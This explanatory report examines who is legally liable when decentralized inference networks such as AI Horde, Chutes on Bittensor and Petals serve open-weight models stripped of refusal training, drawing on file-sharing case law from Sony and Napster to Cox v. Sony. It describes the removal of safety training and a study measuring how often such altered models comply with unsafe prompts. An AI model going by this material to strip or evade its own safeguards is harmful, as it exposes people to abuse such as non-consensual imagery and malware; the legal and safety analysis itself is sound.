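# Liability and enforcement for decentralized networks that serve unrestricted AI models

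## What is a decentralized inference network, and who takes part in answering a request?

A decentralized inference network is a system in which computers owned by many independent people answer requests to AI models under shared software rules. Inference means running a trained model to compute a reply to a request, such as a typed question. Most people get inference from a company such as OpenAI or Google, which trains the model, runs it in data centers under its control and decides what the model should refuse. In a decentralized network, different people do these jobs, and many of them never learn each other's names.

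Some of these networks can run models that have been altered so that they seldom refuse requests. Suppose such a model produces a sexual image of a real person without that person's consent. The victim has to find someone who is legally responsible, and a court has to be able to enforce its order. Both depend on who did what between the prompt and the reply, so this report explains how the networks work before it discusses the law.

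### Open weights and unrestricted models

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer adjusts during training. Developers such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of some models for download, and anyone with the hardware can then run or alter these "open-weight" models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, and users can reach those models only through the company.

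Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse certain requests, such as one for a phishing script. Once the weights are public, the developer has no technical means of stopping others from undoing that training. An unrestricted model is one built or altered to refuse few or no requests. Some of the demand for these models is lawful. Security testers need realistic attacks, and people who build content filters need examples of what to filter.

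Sokhansanj (2025), in the preprint *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, made the first large count of these models on Hugging Face, a public library where developers and hobbyists post models for others to download. By September 9, 2025, the library held 8,608 repositories (folders that usually contain one model each) that matched the study's search. They came from 1,303 accounts and had 43.1 million recorded downloads. Hugging Face held more than two million models on that date, so the unrestricted ones made up less than 0.5% of the total.

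A script searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay", then discarded image generators and other systems that do not produce text. This method can include role-play models that kept all their safety training and miss altered models whose makers do not advertise the change. The count of 8,608 repositories is also not a count of different models, because one altered model can appear several times in different file formats. The account with the most repositories, 1,593, seems to belong to one person and is part of a group of accounts that routinely convert models into other formats.

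The download figure needs similar care because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Someone who rents a new machine every day may download the same model every day, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one download. No figure was available for 837 repositories. For comparison, one popular unaltered model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. Five accounts were responsible for 60.6 percent of the recorded downloads, and twenty accounts for 85.8 percent.

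Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on a set of unsafe prompts, and had another language model grade the answers, with some checking by hand. Vague answers counted as compliance. The altered models complied with 74.1 percent of the prompts on average, and the unaltered ones with 18.8 percent. "Unrestricted" is a matter of degree, since compliance among the altered models ranged from 35 percent for one model to 96 percent for the top two. Model size made no real difference. The selection favored large and recent models, so the average is a poor guide to the whole collection, but the gap between altered and unaltered models is too big for the selection to explain.

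The most common model size in the collection was about eight billion parameters. A model of that size takes up roughly 16 gigabytes and fits on the graphics card of a good home computer. Someone who owns such a card can run the model without a network, so no third party takes part in answering the request. Networks are for people who lack the hardware or want a model too large for it. The count is now more than a year old, and companies already sell altered versions of models that came out in 2026.

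### A volunteer network with one dispatcher: AI Horde

*AI-Horde* (2022), from the non-profit Haidra, is free software for pooling volunteers' graphics cards, and anyone may use its public version. A request goes through the following steps, as Haidra described the service in May 2025.

The user opens a website, game or app that connects to AI Horde, picks a model and writes a prompt. An account is optional, but anonymous users go to the back of the queue. The app sends the request to a central dispatcher, which looks for a volunteer's computer that is online and can do the job. That computer runs the model and returns the text or image to the dispatcher, which sends it to the app. In exchange, the volunteer receives "kudos", points that move their own requests up the queue. The terms of service prohibit buying or selling kudos.

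A node operator is a person who runs one of the computers that execute the model, with or without pay. CTPwiki's *Stable Horde*, a short encyclopedia entry on the project, distinguishes it from a commercial chatbot because the request goes to another user, who lends a graphics card and stored models. An ordinary computer has to hold the prompt in readable form while it runs the model, so a volunteer operator with some technical skill could read it.

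AI Horde relies on volunteers, but every request passes through its central dispatcher, where the operators also run filters. A court that wanted to stop the service in its present form would not need to find the volunteers first. However, the software is open, and Haidra says others can install it themselves within hours.

### A market that pays in tokens: Bittensor and Chutes

Bittensor is a platform that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. It has its own blockchain, a ledger that records who did what and who gets paid. The work is divided among subnets, each a separate market for one digital product, such as storage or inference. According to Bittensor's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* (2026), a subnet's creator defines the task, "miners" compete to perform it, "validators" score the miners' work, and the blockchain turns the scores into payments. The miners are the node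 operators here and have nothing to do with Bitcoin mining. In January 2026 the system issued 3,600 new TAO a day. Within each subnet, 18 percent of the new tokens went to the creator, 41 percent to the validators and 41 percent to the miners.

Chutes is a subnet that sells inference. Its users deal with Chutes Global Corp., a company in Delaware that runs the gateway, meaning the website and programming interface through which people reach the network. According to Chutes' instructions for developers, a person can open an account with only a username or by signing in through Google or GitHub. The user then adds credit by card or in cryptocurrency, chooses a model from the catalog and sends the prompt to the company's internet address.

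Where a request goes next depends on the model. Chutes (2026), in terms of service dated November 1, divides its models into two groups. "Confidential Compute" models run on the miners' machines inside a trusted execution environment, a feature of certain processors that encrypts a running program's memory so that the machine's owner should not be able to read it. Requests for "Standard" models may instead go to an outside inference company, which runs the models on its own servers, possibly in Asia. Chutes then acts as a reseller, and the decentralized network may play no part in answering the request.

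This changed recently. As late as August, Khan (2026) wrote on the company's behalf in *Last Week in Chutes* that every model it served ran in protected hardware.

When a request goes to a miner, Chutes relays it in encrypted form through a central server it calls its validator. The company's security documentation describes miners as anonymous and free to join without permission, and Chutes designed the system on the assumption that some will cheat. The protected machines will start only software that carries the company's cryptographic signature. Each piece of the output comes with a mathematical proof of which model produced it, and the validator can require a miner at any time to show a random slice of the model's files. A miner that has swapped in a cheaper model fails the test and immediately loses its place in the network. The reply returns to the user through the gateway, and the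 miner receives newly issued tokens from the blockchain.

The company does not know who its miners are, but it controls in some detail what they run. It also controls the catalog of models. Agar reports in *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris* that Chutes dropped many of its public models, partly to save money, while it was moving to protected hardware. Users can also publish their own models, which Chutes does not review in advance but reserves the right to remove.

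A decentralized network can still restrict how its models are used. Chutes's terms, for example, forbid child sexual abuse material (CSAM), malware and sexual depictions of real people without their consent, and for Standard models they forbid all sexually explicit content. It is unclear how well the company can enforce these rules on prompts that it has designed its system not to read.

The company also says it does not want to remain the center. Khan describes Chutes as one service provider on a network that should outlast it, and as of August 2026 the plan was for others to follow in Britain and Singapore. Under this plan, if one country restricted a model, the provider there would stop serving it and pass its share of computing capacity to a provider that could lawfully keep serving it.

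### One model spread over many machines: Petals

In AI Horde and Chutes, a node operator runs a whole model. Petals, which researchers in the BigScience collaboration released in 2022, splits a model among volunteers. A language model computes in layers, each of which transforms a long list of numbers and passes the result to the next. The largest open models of 2022 had too many layers for any home computer, so each Petals volunteer holds a few consecutive layers.

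The user's computer turns the prompt into numbers and consults a directory, which the participants' machines maintain jointly, to find a chain of unpaid volunteers who together hold all the model's layers. The numbers pass from one volunteer to the next and then return to the user's computer, which converts them into the next word or piece of a word. This process repeats until the answer is complete. If no one holds one of the blocks of layers, the network can't produce an answer.

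The design has no dispatcher through which every prompt must pass, and no single node operator produces the output. Each volunteer performs part of the calculation and sees only intermediate numbers, although the designers warned that volunteers holding the first layers might be able to reconstruct the prompt from those numbers. This raises the question of whether a person who computes a tenth of an unlawful image has done anything unlawful. File sharing raised a similar question earlier, when users began to upload small fragments of a film.

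### What each participant can see, choose, refuse and earn

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a preprint on governing AI at the inference stage, separates four roles that discussions of AI tend to merge: the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, the user, and the person who later modifies it. The EU's AI Act has its own legal definition of "deployer." Decentralized networks involve more roles than these. The table covers four questions about each participant, which are roughly the ones courts ask about anyone connected to a wrong they did not plainly commit: what they knew, what they contributed, whether they could have prevented it, and whether they profited.

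| Participant | Can see the prompt? | Chooses the model? | Can refuse the request? | Earns money from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | No | Only by deciding what to publish | No; others can alter the training | Usually not |
| Person who altered the model | No | Only by deciding what to publish | No | Usually not |
| Model library | No | Can take a model down, but not the copies people already have | No | Not from the request |
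| Protocol developer (writes and updates the network's software) | Not in that role | Can limit what the software accepts | Only by a rule for everyone | Bittensor: subnet creators receive tokens. AI Horde, Petals: no |
| Gateway | Yes, unless encryption runs from end to end | Decides what to offer | Yes | Chutes: yes. AI Horde: no. Petals can work without one |
| Node operator | AI Horde: could look. Chutes: by design not, for protected models. Petals: intermediate numbers only | AI Horde, Petals: decides what to host. Chutes: cannot substitute another model | Can always disconnect; choosing among requests means reading them | Chutes: yes, in tokens. AI Horde, Petals: no |
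| Token holder | No | No | No | Bittensor: yes, by staking tokens |
| User | Writes it | Picks from what is on offer | Decides whether to send it | No; pays, or uses it free |

The gateway has the most "yes" answers in the table, and it is often a registered company with an address. Participants at the top of the table shaped the model but know nothing about any particular request. Ansari notes that controls that depend on a commercial platform become less effective once people run open weights on their own hardware. This is because the developer, the person who altered the model and the library (the first three rows) have no further contact with the model after publication.

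Encryption can leave a participant with control over a user's access but no knowledge of the user's prompts. When end-to-end encryption is switched on for a protected model at Chutes, neither the gateway nor the miner should be able to read the prompt, but the gateway can still close the user's account. Chutes concedes that the hardware behind this protection has weaknesses. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at another provider, whose server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. A "no" in the first column therefore shows what the engineers intended.

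Token holders on Bittensor have less say in the network than shareholders would have in a company. According to *Governance*, a page of the project's documentation, there is currently no voting on the blockchain. The Opentensor Foundation, a non-profit, holds three keys that jointly authorize changes to the protocol, which could include the rules for payment. Many other cryptocurrency projects do let token holders vote, through what they call a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO.

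### The same product from a single company

A company can sell unrestricted AI without a decentralized network. abliteration.ai does so openly, under the heading *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. It hosts altered models, including a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026, and customers reach them through the same kind of interface that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A programmer whose code already uses OpenAI's service can switch by changing only the web address and the access key. The company advertises to security testers, content moderation teams, researchers and defense contractors.

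Its models are supposed to answer nearly everything, but the customer can set rules that the company's software applies to each request. The software can allow, refuse, rewrite or redact the text, or escalate the matter, and it records the reason. The company promises to retain nothing by default. These are the vendor's own claims, but they show that a business can remove refusals from a model and still use separate software to refuse requests.

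One firm, abliteration.ai, fills most of the roles in the table. It offers the altered model, runs the gateway, is responsible for the servers and collects the money. It can see prompts as they arrive and block them. A victim or regulator would know whom to contact, and the firm could not claim that someone else took the decisive step.

In a decentralized network, someone still writes the prompt, some machine still runs the model, and in the paid networks somebody still gets paid, but knowledge, control and profit no longer sit with the same person. At Chutes, the miner has the machine and a share of the money but, by design, doesn't know what the prompt says, while the company can cut off an account but doesn't own the miners' hardware. In AI Horde, the volunteer may be able to read the prompt but earns nothing. Petals goes furthest in dividing these roles, since no one but the user ever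 needs to have the whole request.

### Some legal vocabulary

Lawyers first sort responsibility by who committed the unlawful act. Direct liability is responsibility for one's own act. For example, a user who orders a fake nude picture of a neighbor and posts it online is directly liable. Secondary liability is responsibility for helping, encouraging or profiting from someone else's unlawful act, so it can exist only if someone else committed one. In older file-sharing disputes, the direct wrongdoer was nearly always the user who copied the song, and the argument was about secondary liability. With AI, it is less clear that the user is the direct wrongdoer, because the user supplies a sentence and someone else's machine makes the picture.

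An intermediary is a person or company that carries, stores or helps people find material that others have made, as an internet provider or a video site does. Many countries give intermediaries a safe harbor, a rule that shields them from liability for other people's content if they meet certain conditions. A common condition is that they remove unlawful material once they learn of it. Gateway and node operators would like to count as intermediaries, but whether they do depends largely on whether a model's output is other people's content.

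Responsibility can be civil or criminal, and the same conduct can give rise to both. In a civil case, an injured person or a public authority sues, usually for money, and generally must show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, the penalty may be prison, and the standard of proof is much higher. For serious crimes, the prosecutor must normally also prove the defendant's state of mind, for instance that the defendant knew what the material was. Such knowledge is hard to prove against a miner whose machine handled only encrypted text.

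Contracts can shift some of this liability, but only between the people who sign them. Chutes makes its users responsible for everything they submit and for how they use the output, and requires them to cover the company's costs if someone sues over either. It also caps its liability to them at the greater of $10,000 or the last 30 days' fees. The neighbor in the fake picture never agreed to these terms and can still sue the company if the law gives grounds.

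The injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is the remedy that affects a network most directly. Anyone who disobeys risks fines or jail for contempt of court. Courts can sometimes issue an injunction against a party that has done nothing wrong, as when a court in Europe orders an internet provider to block a site. But the order has to name somebody, and the court must have power over that person or their property. A judge in Delaware has that power over Chutes Global Corp., but an anonymous miner on another continent may never hear of the order.

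## When did American courts hold the makers of file-sharing services responsible?

American courts developed the rules on who is liable for the actions of a network's users mainly in copyright cases about file sharing. In a peer-to-peer network, users' computers send songs and films directly to one another, and the company that supplies the software never handles the files. Each user who copies a song without permission infringes copyright, but a record label cannot sue millions of people. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), the US Supreme Court accepted that when so many users infringe, suing the software's distributor may be the only practical way to enforce copyright.

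The Court described two forms of secondary liability in copyright law. A contributory infringer intentionally encourages someone else's infringement, and a vicarious infringer profits directly from it while declining to use a right to stop it. The victim of a fake nude picture would usually sue under other laws, which have their own tests for whether people who helped are liable.

### From the video recorder to the central index

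The oldest case concerned the Betamax, an early home video recorder sold by Sony. Universal and Disney sued because buyers copied television programs with it. Sony had no contact with buyers after the sale, so it could not see or stop what they recorded. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) recounts that the Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984 by five votes to four, after one justice changed sides. The Court borrowed a rule from patent law, under which the seller of copying equipment is not a contributory infringer if the equipment is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. The Betamax had such uses. The big sports leagues and the children's television host Fred Rogers were happy for viewers to record their programs to watch later, and the majority held that recording a program for later viewing was lawful even without the owner's permission.

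Napster opened in 1999 and had over 26 million users at its peak in 2001, according to the textbook chapter *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*. Its software sent the names of the music files on each user's computer to a central index. When a user searched the index and clicked on a song, the song came directly from another user's computer without passing through Napster. The company controlled the index and the user accounts but stored none of the music.

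The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in 2001 that the record companies would probably win on both contributory and vicarious liability. Napster risked contributory liability if it learned of specific infringing files on its system and failed to act. It risked vicarious liability because it could search its index and bar users but did not fully use that power. Napster could not comply with the resulting injunction and shut down.

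Aimster kept a central server but arranged not to know what people were sharing. Its software let users of instant-messaging programs swap files and encrypted the transfers. The server matched searches with the files that other users offered. Aimster argued that the encryption kept it from knowing of any particular infringement. In 2003 the appeals court in Chicago rejected this defense and upheld an injunction. Judge Richard Posner wrote that willful blindness, meaning deliberate steps to avoid confirming what one strongly suspects, counts as knowledge in copyright law. Aimster's own tutorial used copyrighted songs as its examples, and the company produced no evidence that anybody had ever used the service lawfully.

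Posner recognized encryption as a means of protecting privacy, but he reasoned that a company that would otherwise be liable cannot escape liability by encrypting the evidence. A gateway such as Chutes could cite privacy as its reason for not reading prompts, though Aimster had little else to cite.

### Software without a central index

Grokster and StreamCast, the maker of Morpheus, built file-sharing programs without the central index that had given Napster its control. Grokster's software kept the index on some users' computers, known as supernodes. Morpheus had no index and passed each search from one computer to the next. Once people had downloaded the programs, neither company could control how they used them. The Ninth Circuit held that distributing the software was lawful under the *Sony* rule because it had substantial lawful uses, even though people mostly used it to infringe.

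In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, without settling how much lawful use is enough. The justices reinterpreted *Sony* as a case about intent. A court may not presume that a company intends infringement merely because it sells a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, but it may consider other evidence of intent. Here, both companies had tried to attract Napster's former users, neither had tried to filter out infringing files, and both sold advertising that brought in more money as more people used the software. The Court added that the lack of a filter could not prove intent on its own.

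After *Grokster*, a developer could give up all control over a network and still be liable for how it had promoted the software. LimeWire was a program for Gnutella, an open network with no central server that other programs could also use. The company behind LimeWire controlled the program and its website, but not Gnutella. In 2010, Judge Kimba Wood of the federal trial court in Manhattan held the company liable for inducement, which means actively encouraging others to infringe. Her reasons were much like those in *Grokster*: the company had courted infringing users, depended on them for its income and made no serious effort to filter. She left the other theories of secondary liability for trial. She also held Mark Gorton, who founded and ran the company, personally liable. In October she ordered LimeWire to stop distributing the software.

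BitTorrent brought back a kind of central index. The protocol splits a file into pieces, which users download and upload at the same time, so no company has to run it. But to find one another, users relied on websites that listed small "torrent" files. Gary Fung ran several of these sites, including isoHunt, along with servers that connected users' computers. He had not invented BitTorrent, and his sites did not store any films.

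The Ninth Circuit held Fung liable in 2013 and made clear that inducement covers online services as well as products. The most important evidence was that Fung had encouraged people to upload torrents for copyrighted works. He had also personally helped users find them. The court's *17.21 Secondary Liability*, a model jury instruction, lists the four elements from that case: the defendant distributed a device or product, people infringed, the defendant's object was to promote infringement, and the device or product caused the infringement.

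BitTorrent also partly answers the question of small contributions. Two adult-film companies have accused Meta of using it to download their films for AI training. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Judge Eumi Lee noted that uploading and downloading both infringe, which Meta did not dispute. The comparison with Petals is limited, because a piece of a film is part of an existing work, while the numbers a Petals volunteer computes are an intermediate step toward a text that does not yet exist.

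Lee's order also shows how hard it can be to identify a participant. Under an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, proof that an internet address is registered to someone does not show that this person infringed. The film companies have overcome this problem for now because many addresses seemed to be downloading in a coordinated pattern. Someone suing an unknown node operator might have only one address to start with.

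### Cox v. Sony

By 2026 Sony was a plaintiff instead of a defendant. Its music company and other labels had sued Cox Communications, which sells internet access to about six million subscribers, because some subscribers shared music over BitTorrent. The labels hired MarkMonitor to trace infringing copies to particular connections, and the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement in about two years.

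Cox's policy was to warn subscribers, then suspend them, and to consider ending their service after 13 notices. The labels said it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 percent of the infringement identified.

In 2019 a Virginia jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion. *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (Stohr, 2026) puts the award at almost $100,000 per infringement. The Fourth Circuit (2024), the regional appeals court, upheld the contributory verdict, which covered 10,017 works, but threw out the vicarious verdict and ordered a new trial on damages.

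On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the contributory verdict as well. All nine justices agreed on the result, and seven joined the opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas, which FindLaw reproduces. Thomas wrote that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to infringe with its service. A copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways:

- **Inducement:** the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts.
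- **A service tailored to infringement:** the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

A company is not liable merely because it knows that customers infringe and does too little about it. Cox had not promoted infringement and had discouraged it with warnings, and internet access has lawful uses.

For more than fifty years, lower courts had also accepted a broader standard, material contribution, which made a company liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. According to Ochoa, the majority seems to have rejected that standard. If so, the contributory half of the *Napster* ruling is in doubt, because it rested on Napster knowing about specific files and failing to act. The vicarious half still stands, since the Supreme Court had declined to review that part of the case against Cox.

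Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting contributory liability to two forms. She argued that *Sony* and *Grokster* had allowed for other judge-made rules, such as aiding and abetting, which means helping someone commit a wrong with the intent that it succeed. Knowledge can sometimes establish that intent, and she gave the example of someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. Cox knew much less, because a notice identified only a connection, which might serve a family, a neighbor with the password or a small internet provider with thousands of customers of its own.

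Sotomayor also warned that internet providers now have little reason to meet the conditions of the copyright safe harbor, such as ending service to repeat infringers. Thomas answered that the safe harbor provides a defense and does not create liability. Soon afterward, Google dropped its safe-harbor defense in a suit over advertisements for counterfeit textbooks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026).

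Sotomayor's test would probably be harder for an AI gateway operator to meet than for an internet provider. An operator that can read prompts knows what each account requested, whereas Cox knew only which connection someone had used. Her view is the minority one in copyright law. But aiding and abetting can still create civil liability in other fields, so an operator that wins a copyright case under *Cox* could lose a case about a different harm.

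### How lower courts have applied Cox to AI companies

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicted that the *Cox* ruling would make it harder to hold AI companies liable for infringement by their users. So far, many plaintiffs have dropped these claims before a judge could rule on them. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of New York allowed news publishers to pursue OpenAI for contributory infringement, as Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reported. After *Cox*, the publishers agreed to drop the claims based on material contribution.

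Stein dismissed those claims for good in August 2026, according to *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. He also refused to let The New York Times and the Daily News add new theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints. He did not rule on whether *Cox* protects a company whose model reproduces an article at a user's request.

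Courts have let claims proceed when the plaintiff could identify something the company itself did. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) summarizes a suit by three film studios against the companies behind Hailuo AI, a Chinese service that makes images and short videos. The defendants had advertised it with pictures of the studios' characters and paid Instagram users to do the same. The judge found this sufficient to plead inducement. The judge also refused to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, because the defendants, based in Shanghai and Singapore, had applied for a US trademark. A gateway operator abroad that wants American customers could easily create a similar connection to the US.

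A case against the chipmaker NVIDIA tested the idea of a tailored service. Authors suing the company say that it gave customers scripts (small programs) for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA (2026) argued in its brief that the scripts belonged to a general platform for developing AI, with many legitimate uses. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that Judge Jon Tigar looked at the scripts instead of the whole platform. The authors alleged that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement, and he let the claim go ahead. He also allowed a claim of inducement, although NVIDIA had not advertised any infringing use, because distributing the code could itself be encouragement.

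A ruling against Twitter, now X, is harder to reconcile with *Cox*. A photographer said the company had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), an article by another law firm, reports that the judge allowed the claims and distinguished *Cox* in a footnote, because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Yet Thomas wrote that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it cannot establish liability. The judge ruled only six days after the Supreme Court did, and a footnote is a weak basis for an exception to its rule.

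In all these cases, the judges assumed that the plaintiff's allegations were true in order to decide whether a claim could proceed. None of the companies has lost at trial on these claims. The lower courts also haven't settled on one wording of the law. The Ninth Circuit revised its model jury instruction in June 2026 and added *Cox* to the commentary, but left "materially contributed to" in the instruction. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that another California judge, without mentioning *Cox*, let a contributory claim against Meta continue.

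Midjourney, which sells an image generator, has asked a court to apply *Cox* to a claim brought by Disney and other studios. The studios answer that the decision still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney filed a reply in late August, which MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) summarizes as arguing that the studios have shown no clear encouragement of infringement.

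*Cox* protects a company only from liability for what other people do. In the Hailuo case, the studios also accuse the defendants of direct infringement, arguing that the defendants' own system produces the pictures. The judge let that claim proceed too. Direct infringement requires no intent, so if courts decide that whoever runs the model makes the copy, a node operator could be liable without having encouraged anyone to infringe.

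### Two imagined networks

A hypothetical decentralized network, the "catalog network", offers several hundred models, a few of them unrestricted. Its gateway describes them all in neutral terms and forbids infringement. Some users still get a model to write out long passages from copyrighted novels, and the publishers send infringement notices.

Another hypothetical network, called the single-model network here, offers one unrestricted image model. Its gateway advertises with pictures of famous film characters and promises to generate whatever other services refuse to.

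The catalog network should win under both tests in *Cox* because it has not promoted infringement and a large collection of models has lawful uses. The notices make it aware of infringement, but knowledge alone is not enough to make it liable. Answering the notices would still be wise, given what happened to Twitter.

The publishers would have a stronger argument if they focused on one model in the catalog. If someone had trained a model specifically to recite one novelist's works, the publishers could argue, as the authors did against NVIDIA, that the court should consider that model alone. If a user had uploaded the model, the gateway could reasonably reply that NVIDIA was accused of writing and distributing its scripts itself. That reply would be weaker if the gateway had chosen or promoted the model.

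The single-model network would probably lose on inducement. Its advertisements resemble Hailuo's, and its promise to draw what others refuse supports the studios' account of its purpose. The studios would still have to prove that users infringed and that the service caused the infringement. If the gateway had advertised malware or forged documents, those advertisements might help a prosecutor but would not prove an intent to infringe copyright.

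The gateway's advertisements do not prove what others in the network intended, so a plaintiff would need evidence about each of them. A node operator may have joined without seeing the advertisements, and the protocol developer may have written software that runs any model. A developer who also wrote the advertisements could be held personally liable, as Gorton was for LimeWire's conduct.

### Does an unrestricted model have substantial lawful uses?

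If the single-model network had never advertised, the studios would have to show that its service was tailored to infringement. The network would begin its defense with *Sony*, where it was enough that the product was capable of substantial lawful use. An unrestricted model can still do nearly everything the original could, such as summarize a report or draw a landscape. Some people, such as security testers and the makers of content filters, need it because it does not refuse. Developers also train models to refuse many legal requests, such as requests for violent fiction, so a refusal reflects the developer's policy and does not establish that a request is illegal.

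The studios would answer that the court should consider only what the alteration adds. Somebody who wants a landscape can use the original model, so the altered one must attract people whose requests the original refused. This resembles Tigar's approach to the NVIDIA scripts. The studios could also ask for evidence of what people do with the model, as Posner did in *Aimster*, in which case a list of possible lawful uses would not be enough.

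The Supreme Court has never settled how much lawful use a service needs. In *Grokster*, six justices split evenly on the question, three with Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion and three with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's, counting Breyer and Ginsburg themselves. Breyer thought it was enough that about a tenth of the files on the network appeared to be lawful, which was close to the share of authorized recording in *Sony*. Ginsburg thought people used the service overwhelmingly to infringe and saw little proof of lawful use. Thomas took his wording of the tailored-service test from Ginsburg, which gives plaintiffs some reason to argue that actual use matters.

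The network still has the better argument, at least in copyright. Ordinary models refuse many requests because they are dangerous or offensive, which has nothing to do with copying, so removing refusals is little evidence of infringement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026) likewise predicts that lawful uses will defeat nearly every claim of this kind against AI companies. The answer could be different for a model trained to reproduce one studio's characters that did little else well.

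### Does payment per request create vicarious liability?

Vicarious liability requires neither intent nor knowledge, so a network that never advertised or read a prompt could still face it. The plaintiff must show that the defendant profited directly from the infringement and had the right and ability to stop it. Courts have applied this rule to owners of entertainment venues where bands played songs without permission.

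The Fourth Circuit held that Cox was not vicariously liable because its subscribers paid a flat monthly fee, so their infringement earned the company nothing extra. Inference services often charge by use, in which case every infringing request brings in money. Music publishers made this argument against Anthropic, and *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (Loeb & Loeb, 2025) reports that the court accepted that payment for each prompt and reply was a direct financial benefit. The court still dismissed the vicarious claim. The publishers have since dropped their vicarious claims, AI Musicpreneur reports, although the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* did not address vicarious liability.

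Payment per request removes the reason Cox escaped vicarious liability, but it may not be enough to make a network liable, because a lawful request earns just as much as an infringing one. In the NVIDIA case, Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim partly because the plaintiffs had offered no facts showing that access to the infringing material drew customers. The catalog network could argue that people come for its hundreds of models and that infringement is incidental. The single-model network would have trouble arguing this, because its own advertisements show what it thought would attract people.

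The plaintiff must also prove control. Tigar found that NVIDIA controlled its own tools but, on the facts alleged, could not stop customers from obtaining or using the pirated books. A gateway has more control, closer to Napster's, because it can close an account or withdraw a model. But the Ninth Circuit limited Napster's duty to police its service to what the system's design allowed, and a gateway that cannot read encrypted prompts cannot pick out the infringing ones. A plaintiff could answer that the gateway does not need to read prompts to withdraw a model that people mainly use to infringe.

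Node operators have less control and, in some networks, no income. A Chutes miner profits but has little control beyond disconnecting. An AI Horde volunteer earns only kudos, but a court might still find a financial benefit, since the Ninth Circuit found one in Napster's growing user base while the service was free. Both profit and control would be hard to prove against a Petals volunteer.

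## How did courts elsewhere treat software makers, indexes and people who ran relays?

Courts outside the United States dealt with many of the same file-sharing programs under different laws. Some of the cases were criminal, and in others courts found that the people who ran a service had infringed copyright themselves. European courts have also ruled on people who merely let strangers' traffic pass through their internet connections, which is closer to what a node operator does than anything the software companies did.

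### Makers of file-sharing software

Kazaa, a peer-to-peer program from the Netherlands, kept its index on some of its users' computers, as Grokster's program did. In November 2001, Buma/Stemra, which manages music rights in the Netherlands, obtained an order against the company from an Amsterdam judge. The company had 14 days to make it impossible to infringe copyright in Dutch-administered music with the program, or pay 100,000 guilders a day. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal set the order aside on March 28, 2002, in *BUMA & STEMRA v. Kazaa*.

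The appeal judges accepted that Kazaa could not obey the order. A professor of internet applications had testified that the program worked without the company's servers and that copyrighted files carried no standard mark that software could recognize. He also found that Kazaa's decision to close its website after the first ruling had hardly affected the number of users. The judges also held that any infringing acts were the users' own, because supplying the means to copy a work is not copying it, and their reasoning hardly depended on what the company knew.

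The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. Van Daalen (2004), in *Supreme Court Decides on Peer-to-Peer File-Sharing Issue*, explains that the Dutch Supreme Court left it standing in December 2003 without deciding the merits, and that the whole case took place in preliminary proceedings. By the time the company won, the 2001 order had already forced it to sell its main assets to an Australian company, according to the legal news service Out-Law News.

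Sharman Networks took over Kazaa in early 2002 and ran it from Sydney, where 30 music companies sued. In *Universal Music Australia Pty Ltd v Sharman License Holdings Ltd* (2005), Justice Murray Wilcox of the Federal Court of Australia agreed with the Dutch judges that the users, not the company, were sharing the music. But Australian law also makes it an infringement to "authorise" someone else's infringing act, and he held six of the ten defendants, including two individuals, liable for that.

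Sharman had long known that people widely used Kazaa to share copyrighted files and that its warnings did little to stop them. It had not used filters that would have reduced the sharing, and it earned more from advertising when people shared more. On its website, Sharman urged users to share more files and to "Join the Revolution" against the record companies. Wilcox thought that a young audience would take this as encouragement to ignore copyright, although Sharman never said so outright.

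The two courts reached opposite results about the same program partly because the Amsterdam order required Kazaa to end infringement, which it could not do, while Wilcox asked whether Sharman could reduce infringement, and it could. His order let Kazaa continue if new versions contained a compulsory filter for titles and performers that the record companies listed, or if its search for licensed works returned only licensed copies of those titles. A protocol developer who can't stop misuse of a model might still be able to make new versions of the software reject that model.

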